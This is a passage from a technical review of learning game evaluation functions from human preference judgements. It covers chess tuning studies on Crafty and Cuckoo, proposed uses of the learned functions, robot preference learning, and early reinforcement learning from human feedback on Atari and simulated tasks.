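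Agreement with people is also a limited measure of quality. Gomboc and colleagues expected further search to bring smaller gains, partly because human grades become less accurate relative to a program as it searches more deeply. A program that judged positions better than the annotators would lose agreement wherever it corrected their mistakes.

### The Crafty matches

The main test used the run in which all eleven weights started at 50, which made a bishop or a knight worth half a pawn. At intervals, Gomboc and colleagues played a match between Crafty with the learned weights and Crafty with its default weights.

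Two copies of a chess program tend to repeat the same games if they always start from the same position. Gomboc and colleagues therefore used two sets of starting positions, 30 roughly balanced ones chosen by the grandmaster John Nunn and 200 common ones collected by the chess programmer Don Dailey. Each side played every position once as White and once as Black, which makes 60 games for the first set and 400 for the second. These were the scores of the tuned program, with a draw counting as half a win:

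| Rounds of tuning | 60 games | 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

A score of 2.4 per cent corresponds to a deficit of about 645 Elo points, and after 300 rounds the tuned program had recovered all of it. Most of this recovery probably came from the values of the bishop and the knight. Gomboc and colleagues conclude that the learned weights perform about as well as those Crafty's author had adjusted by hand over years of games. They compare this with earlier work on the checkers program Chinook, in which temporal-difference learning produced weights as good as the hand-tuned ones.

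To judge how exact these scores are, let $w$ be the share of wins, $d$ the share of draws, $p = w + d/2$ the score and $n$ the number of games. If the games are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w + d/4 - p^2}{n}}.$$

The margins given here are about two standard errors, a range that contains the true score 95 per cent of the time. After 300 rounds, the tuned program won 128 of the 400 games, drew 152 and lost 120, a score of 51.0 per cent with a margin of 3.9 points. That is compatible with being 20 Elo points weaker than the default or more than 30 points stronger. The 51.0 per cent score is also the best of seven results. Over the last four matches, the tuned program scored 48.8 per cent in 1,600 games, with a margin of about two points. This is compatible with the claim of equal strength, although a small deficit is also possible.

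### When agreement rises and play gets worse

After 300 rounds, tau kept rising but the match results stopped improving. Gomboc and colleagues noticed a gradual decline in the results of the 60-game matches and played the 400-game matches partly to check it. In those matches too, the weights from rounds 300 and 400 did better than the later ones.

A likely explanation is that tuning had passed the point where closer agreement with the annotators helps the program play. At first, the easiest way to raise tau is to correct large mistakes, such as valuing a bishop at half a pawn, which also makes the program much stronger. Once these are fixed, tau can still rise if the weights adapt to the annotators' habits or to the mix of positions in the sample. These gains count equally toward tau, but they don't help in a game and may do harm. Gomboc and colleagues saw signs of this in the later rounds,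 where the two king-safety weights seemed to drift together as they did in the run that started from the default weights.

The Deep Thought team had likewise found that their best settings came before agreement with grandmasters' moves reached its maximum.

The decline itself is uncertain. In the longer matches, the weights from rounds 300 and 400 scored 50.6 per cent in 800 games, and those from rounds 500 and 600 scored 47.1 per cent. The difference of 3.5 points is smaller than its margin of error, which is 3.9 points. Much of the difference comes from the poor result at round 500, and by round 600 the program had nearly recovered. The run that started from the default weights is a clearer example, because its score fell to 34 per cent while tau rose.

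Gomboc and colleagues also suggest that the weights may have overfitted the 32,768 positions in the sample. They propose computing tau on a second set of positions not used for tuning, but they did not have such a set. If tau rose on the training positions but fell on the second set, the cause would be overfitting, and more positions should help. If tau rose on both sets while the program played worse, the fault would lie in the objective or in how annotators choose positions, and more positions of the same kind would not help. With only eleven weights, the second possibility seems more likely.

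### Why only one study matched the hand-set weights

The two studies had the same basic idea but differed in almost every part of the method:

| | Crafty study | Cuckoo study |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 11, with the rest left as they were | 16 for the main features, or 650 |
| Search before each training score | up to 16,384 positions | none |
| Objective | tau | hinge loss, later also logistic loss |
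| Training data | 32,768 positions, paired across games | up to 5 million position comparisons, within games |
| Reference program | Crafty | Cuckoo |
| Best result | about equal | weaker than the original |

Wirth and Fürnkranz tested several explanations for their result. A shortage of data can't explain it for the function with sixteen weights, which hardly improved after the first quarter of the games. The choice of positions did matter. In Wirth's comparison of methods, using a quiescence search without following the annotator's line always came last. According to the dissertation, the 2012 study used this method, although the 2012 paper says that the program also followed the lines. Even with the best method, the learned function fell short of the original.

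Wirth also found that replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss made the learned function substantially stronger in matches of 200 games, though still weaker than the original. He concluded that noise in the annotations was a large part of the problem.

To find out whether the data also lacked information, Wirth removed every comparison that disagreed with Cuckoo's original weights and trained again. Both losses now recovered the original function, even from a random tenth of the remaining comparisons. This shows that the algorithm works and that the remaining comparisons are varied enough to determine the weights. Wirth infers that the annotations were noisy but contained enough information. The test can't establish that, because he used the original weights to select the data. If an annotator correctly prefers a position in which White has sacrificed a knight for an attack, but Cuckoo's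 weights rank it lower, the filter removes the comparison. It therefore removes the misleading effect of selective annotation as well as the annotators' mistakes.

Which weights the learner could change explains more than how many weights there were. In the Crafty study, pawns, rooks and queens kept their hand-set values, so the program could misjudge bishops and knights but could not undervalue material as a whole. In the Cuckoo study, one weight controlled the entire material difference, and the learner could lower it. Wirth reports that, on a scale where each of Cuckoo's original weights is 1, training on all the position comparisons gave material a weight of 0.13 and threats against pieces 2.84. The comparisons with removed pieces raised the material weight only to 0.34.

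An experiment could fix the material weight and fit the other fifteen. Arthur Samuel did something similar in his early checkers program, where he fixed the value of an extra piece and let the other weights vary. Wirth and Fürnkranz do not report such a test, so it remains a conjecture that letting the material weight vary caused much of the gap.

Some evidence supports searching during training. Gomboc and colleagues failed without a proper search, had mixed results when they searched 1,024 positions per score, and did better with 16,384. They also improved their tuning procedure along the way and published no figures for the failures, so this was not a controlled test. In the journal article, they expected that scoring positions without a search would work acceptably with more training data. The Cuckoo study had much more data and still fell short, which counts against that expectation,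 although it used a different program and objective.

The Chinook researchers had found that a program learning from temporal differences should search as deeply in training as it will in play. Gomboc and colleagues thought this need not apply when the grades come from outside the program and stay fixed. The Cuckoo study used fixed features, so it does not test this.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. Neither group tried both objectives on the same positions, or compared pairing positions within games with pairing them across games. *Chess Informant* and ChessBase annotators may differ in ways that affect learning. Crafty may also have been easier to match because its author had adjusted its weights for play against people on internet servers, and those weights may not be the best against another program.

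How the two searches for weights ended may also have mattered. Hill climbing produced a series of weights, and matches showed Gomboc and colleagues that some intermediate ones were the strongest. The ranking SVM goes straight to the optimum of its objective. If greater agreement with annotators stops improving play before agreement reaches its maximum, the Cuckoo study may never have tested the best weights in a game.

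### Judging a claim of success

A reader can check a claim that a learned function equals a hand-tuned one with a few questions:

1. Did the researchers keep whole games out of the training set, or only individual comparisons?
2. How well does a trivial rule do on the same test? In the Crafty study's collection, a rule that looks only at whose turn it is agrees with the annotators more than Crafty does at depth 3.
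3. How many games did the programs play? In a 60-game match, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, or 70 Elo points, so an even score is compatible with a true score of 40 or 60 per cent. To reduce the margin to two points takes about 1,500 games.
4. Did the researchers pick the best weights by their match results and then report those same matches? If so, the score is probably too high, and they should play new games with the chosen weights.
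5. Which parts of the function kept their hand-set values? The more of them there are, the less the learner had to find out.
6. Did the function face more than one opponent? In the Othello tournament, the function that did best against weak players lost to its closest rival when they met.

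## Uses proposed for the learned function, and what became of them

Gomboc and colleagues tuned Crafty to improve its play, but they also proposed several other uses for a function fitted to human grades and for the measure of agreement used to fit it. Some of these uses concern the people who write annotations, and others concern rival programs or the tuned program.

### Imitating players and grading annotators

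Computer-chess hobbyists like to look for weights that make a program play like their favourite player. Gomboc and colleagues suggested instead tuning the weights on positions the player had graded in his opening books and in *Chess Informant*, until the program's scores ranked those positions as he had. If he valued an attack more than an extra pawn, the weights should reflect that.

A program using weights learned from one player's judgements would share that player's tastes but not make the same mistakes, because it would still search ahead and see threats that the player might miss. The chess functions that Paulsen and Fürnkranz trained on players of different strengths had the same problem, because searching removed most of the weakness they were meant to copy.

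Maia, a set of neural networks released in 2020, avoids this by learning from moves and not searching. Its developers trained each network on online games between players of similar rating, and each network was best at predicting the moves of players near that rating. The predicted moves include blunders, which rarely appear in the considered judgements that players publish.

Gomboc and colleagues proposed reversing the roles of human and program to measure how careful an annotator is. They would compute tau between the annotator's grades and a program's scores after a reasonable amount of search.

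Tau would need adjusting first, because it depends on how an annotator spreads his grades. Suppose two annotators each grade 100 positions, and the program's scores never contradict either of them. One marks 50 positions = and 50 ±, while the other uses five grades equally often. Their taus are 0.51 and 0.81, because pairs with equal grades still count in the denominator. Leaving out those pairs raises both taus to 1.

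Even then, grading crushing advantages is easier than grading subtle ones, so a fair test would have all the annotators grade the same positions. It should also use a program they could not have consulted, because otherwise annotators who copied its evaluations would score too well. *Picking the Amateur's Mind* (Scheible and Schütze, 2014) addresses the related problem of predicting chess players' strength from their annotations of games.

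### Modelling an opponent's evaluation

Companies that sell chess programs play many games against their competitors' products. Gomboc and colleagues pointed out that a company could fit its own evaluation function to a rival's assessments to model how the rival judges positions. They thought minimising squared errors might work better for recovering the rival's exact weights than tau, which uses only the order of the scores.

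A program normally assumes that its opponent evaluates positions as it does. With a model, it could predict the opponent's reply using the opponent's function and judge the resulting position using its own. Suppose White has a safe move worth 20 hundredths of a pawn and a risky one that allows two replies. All the scores are from White's side, so Black wants them low:

| Black's reply | White's own score | Black's score, according to the model |
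|---|---|---|
| X | +80 | −30 |
| Y | −50 | +10 |

With ordinary minimax, White assumes Black will reply with Y, rates the risky move at −50 and plays the safe one. With the model, White expects Black to choose X, rates the risky move at +80 and plays it. This goes wrong if the model is inaccurate and Black replies with Y. It also goes wrong if the model is accurate but Black is right about X, because White then ends up in a bad position. Gomboc and colleagues therefore expected the method to help the program with the more accurate evaluation. The other program's developers would at least learn from its losses where their evaluation function was wrong.

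When Gomboc and colleagues presented the idea at a conference held alongside the 2003 World Computer Chess Championship, it disturbed more than one commercial developer. Some planned to make the next versions of their programs harder to copy. They discussed hiding the program's expected line of play at low search depths, shortening it, and slightly altering the displayed scores.

The score is for the position at the end of the expected line. If developers hide that line, a competitor cannot easily tell which features produced the score. But customers buy chess programs partly to see this analysis, so developers could not hide much of it without annoying them.

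### Human symbols and missing features

Many players would find ± easier to read than "+0.85". Gomboc and colleagues wanted to convert Crafty's scores into the seven symbols as realistically as possible, so that the program could show both. One way is to choose six cut-off scores that divide the scale into seven bands, and adjust them until the bands match annotators' grades as often as possible.

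The choice of positions would affect the cut-offs. The *Chess Informant* collection has almost twice as many positions marked +− as ⩲, so cut-offs chosen to match the most grades would probably make the program report a decisive advantage too often. A sample with equal numbers of each grade would reduce this bias. The cut-offs would also have to be refitted whenever the weights changed, because the order of the positions alone does not determine the scale of their scores.

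To determine how finely a program should score positions, Gomboc and colleagues also suggested making the scores gradually less precise and measuring how tau changes. Very fine distinctions slow the search because it can rule out fewer moves early, but very coarse ones guide it badly.

The positions where Crafty and the annotators disagree most may suggest new features, and tau is a quick way to test a candidate. With the candidate's weight set to one and all other weights set to zero, tau measures how well that feature alone ranks positions. But features can interact, so one that looks useless alone may help in combination. To test two together, Gomboc and colleagues propose holding one weight constant and optimising the other.

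A feature can have a high tau without being useful. On the *Chess Informant* positions, a feature that recorded only whose turn it was would have a tau of 0.43, because of when annotators write their symbols. Testing candidate features on the sample balanced by grade and side to move would be safer.

Gomboc and colleagues considered missing features a bigger problem than badly chosen weights. Crafty's author had made the program avoid blocked positions, but Gomboc's group would have let it enter them, accepted the losses and added features that helped it play such positions. They thought researchers already knew how to learn weights well and should return to generating features automatically.

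### Combining annotations with self-play

Wirth and Fürnkranz planned to combine annotations with self-play for the Cuckoo function, using either one to fine-tune what the program had learned from the other. They thought people typically learn chess this way.

Self-play can teach the obvious facts about material that annotators leave out. It is less suited to teaching the value of a slightly better pawn structure, because the structure may not affect the result until forty moves later. A grandmaster's ⩲ is more direct evidence of that value.

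In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues advise that, where the best possible play matters, annotations be used only for a first solution, which another preference-based method then refines.

If training has two stages, though, the second can undo the first. Given sixteen weights and plenty of games, self-play might reach much the same weights from any sensible starting point, in which case the annotations would only save time. To keep the influence of both, a learner could minimise two errors together:

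$$\sum_i \max(0,\,1-d_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_t \big(U(s_{t+1})-U(s_t)\big)^2.$$

The first sum is the hinge loss on the annotators' comparisons. The second penalises sudden changes in the score between successive positions in the program's own games, with each final position fixed at the value of the result. The weight $\lambda$ controls the influence of self-play. The two sums have to use compatible scales. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a margin of 1 between ⩲ and ± would use up half the range, so the margin would have to be much smaller.

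In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and self-play, without human games or annotations, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. Its neural network took the board as input instead of a list of handmade features, so it learned its own features. Human judgements are therefore unnecessary for reaching top strength in chess, given enough computing power. But AlphaZero differed from Cuckoo in almost everything else, so it does not show how much self-play would have improved a weighted sum of sixteen features.

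Gomboc and colleagues had also noted that the grades for tuning could come from a deeper search or a stronger program instead of people. Stockfish's developers did something similar in 2020, when they added a neural network trained on scores from the program's own searches. For improving playing strength, such scores have an advantage over annotations because a program can produce as many as it needs, including for positions that no annotator would grade. But they can't replace human grades when the aim is to imitate a person or show what a human expert would think.

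### Robots that learn from comparisons of states

Robots have no equivalent of an annotated game collection, so researchers have to obtain comparisons in other ways. In 2010, Zucker and colleagues used state preferences for a robot that moved over terrain. According to the survey, the user chose which examples to compare, a ranking SVM fitted the utility function, and a planning algorithm searched for actions that led to high-utility states. The method is similar to the Cuckoo study's, but uses a planner instead of minimax.

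The planner has to predict where each action will lead. In chess it can do this exactly from the rules, but a robot has only an approximate model of the world. Wirth and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit small errors in the model and produce a plan that fails on the real robot.

In *Direct Value Learning*, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues (2012) obtained comparisons without asking anyone to judge individual states. They wanted one robot to follow another, and they relied on the observation that a good situation tends to get worse without intelligent action. They placed the follower directly behind the leader and drove both straight ahead. Neither robot moved perfectly straight, so they drifted apart until the follower lost sight of the leader. The learner could therefore treat each camera image as better than every later one from the same run.

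They recorded eleven runs of 128 images. Each run yields 8,128 comparisons, for a total of about 89,000. The learner described each image by 4,800 numbers, which counted the visual landmarks in small blocks of pixels. It fitted a weighted sum of these numbers using the same method as a ranking SVM, without anyone having to program the robot to recognise the leader.

To act on this function, the follower also needed to predict what it would see after turning left, turning right or going straight. Meunier and colleagues approximated this by shifting the latest image sideways and scoring the result, because if the robot had turned right, it would have seen roughly the same picture shifted to the left. The scores showed which action would have been best one step earlier, and the robot then took that action, on the assumption that its surroundings had changed little since.

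In the tests, the leader steered around obstacles, sometimes turning abruptly, which it had never done in training. The follower kept up for more than 60 steps, about 30 seconds, in roughly 40 per cent of attempts. In the training runs, where neither robot steered, the follower had lost the leader after 53 steps on average. The tests were harder than the training runs, so comparing these figures understates the improvement, but there were only five test runs per controller. Meunier and colleagues admit that a programmer could easily have written a controller that did as well.

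The robot followed better with comparisons, though, than when the learner had to give every image taken at step $t$ the value $-t$. That target treats step 50 as equally bad in every run, although the follower may still see the leader in one run and have lost it in another. Comparisons within a run don't require images from different runs to have the same value.

The comparisons still rely on the assumption that things keep getting worse, which stops being true once the leader is out of sight. If the follower loses the leader after 53 of the 128 steps, about a third of the comparisons rank two images taken after that point. Deliberately including irrelevant images at the start of the training runs, such as a view of an experimenter's feet, made the method perform worse, but it still did better than with numerical targets.

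Meunier and colleagues suggested, but had not tried, teaching robots to dock with each other in the same way, by starting them docked and letting them wander off.

### Other applications in the 2017 survey

The other robot projects in the survey compared whole movements instead of states. Kupcsik and colleagues trained a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person, who might be sitting or running. The person compared handovers and could also score them from 1 to 10. The robot improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many comparisons this took or how far the result was from the best possible.

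Jain and colleagues worked mainly in simulation, on 35 tasks such as pouring water or moving a knife near a person. A user could pick the best of several movements or supply a better one. After 20 rounds of this feedback, the learned ranking scored between 0.78 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

Medical treatment is the field's usual example of an outcome that is hard to score numerically. A 2015 project by Wirth and Fürnkranz, listed by the German computing centre HKHLR, starts from the premise that any treatment the patient survives is preferable to one in which the patient dies. In practice, several researchers tested their algorithms on a simulated cancer treatment task adapted from one with numerical rewards, so the preferences came from the simulation and not from doctors.

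Real treatments would also be harder to rank. One patient may have a smaller tumour while another suffers fewer side effects, and a doctor may be unwilling to call either outcome better. According to the survey, no method based on a utility function could offer a set of reasonable alternatives in such cases, or guarantee a limit on how bad the worst outcome might be. Such a limit matters more in medicine than in chess.

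### From single states to clips of behaviour

All these methods needed either an expert or a convenient source of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to learn from people with no special knowledge of the task, so they had such people compare short clips of a program playing Atari video games or controlling a simulated robot.

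Judging a clip is a compromise between judging a single state, which takes foresight, and judging a whole game, which makes credit assignment hardest. The judge sees only a few moments of behaviour, so the learning algorithm has fewer actions to which it could attribute the judgement.

The program learned to act while people were still judging it:

1. It acted in the game or simulation and recorded what it did.
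2. Several reward models, all trained on the comparisons so far, predicted which of two clips a person would prefer. The program asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed most.
3. The models were then retrained with the new answers.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the program's behaviour to earn more of the predicted reward, and the cycle began again.

A clip's utility is the sum of the rewards that a model assigns to its actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the probability of a preference as depending exponentially on this sum, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a constant rate of mistakes. A total of 3 could come from three actions worth 1 each or from one action worth 3. A single comparison cannot distinguish these cases, so the learner needs other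 clips in which the actions occur in different combinations.

*Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) reports that contractors read a description of the task or played the Atari game for five minutes before they began judging. They took three to five seconds over each comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. At that pace, they made between 360 and 6,000 comparisons per task. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach complex new behaviours, including a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

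Earlier methods usually solved simpler problems, the standard small control tasks, with 5 to 40 comparisons, although a simulated judge supplied most of them. The chess function needed over two million comparisons for its best results, but these required no extra effort from anyone because the annotations already existed and one grade produces many comparisons.

The contractors' answers worked almost as well as simulated ones based on the game's real score. They worked better in the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded progress that the score ignored. The method failed with human judges in Q*bert, which Akrour attributes to the game being too abstract. A clip of such a game may show too little for a layman to see which actions helped.

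The contractors were told to judge what the program did in the clip and disregard the situation it was in, such as how many lives it had left. A chess annotator grading a position instead judges the situation and disregards the play that led to it. If White is a queen ahead and carelessly loses a pawn, the position is still +−, but someone judging a clip of that play should mark it down.

Christiano and colleagues could draw on many more possible judges, and their program did not need to know in advance where each action would lead. But it had to work out the long-term consequences by trial and error, whereas a grandmaster who marks a position ± has already considered them.

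Trial and error is slow when rewards are far apart. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds recordings of expert play. The program first imitates the expert, then improves using a reward model trained on the recordings and clip comparisons. This let it learn games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

The approach, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now mostly used to train language models. Outside that field, the number of comparisons it needs is still an obstacle. Akrour's project aims to help farmers decide when to plant, water and fertilise, using a simulator that covers 42 crops. The best compromise between yield and cost differs between farmers, so each farmer would have to judge the program's strategies. Current methods based on deep neural networks need more than 500 comparisons, which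 he thinks is probably too many to ask for.
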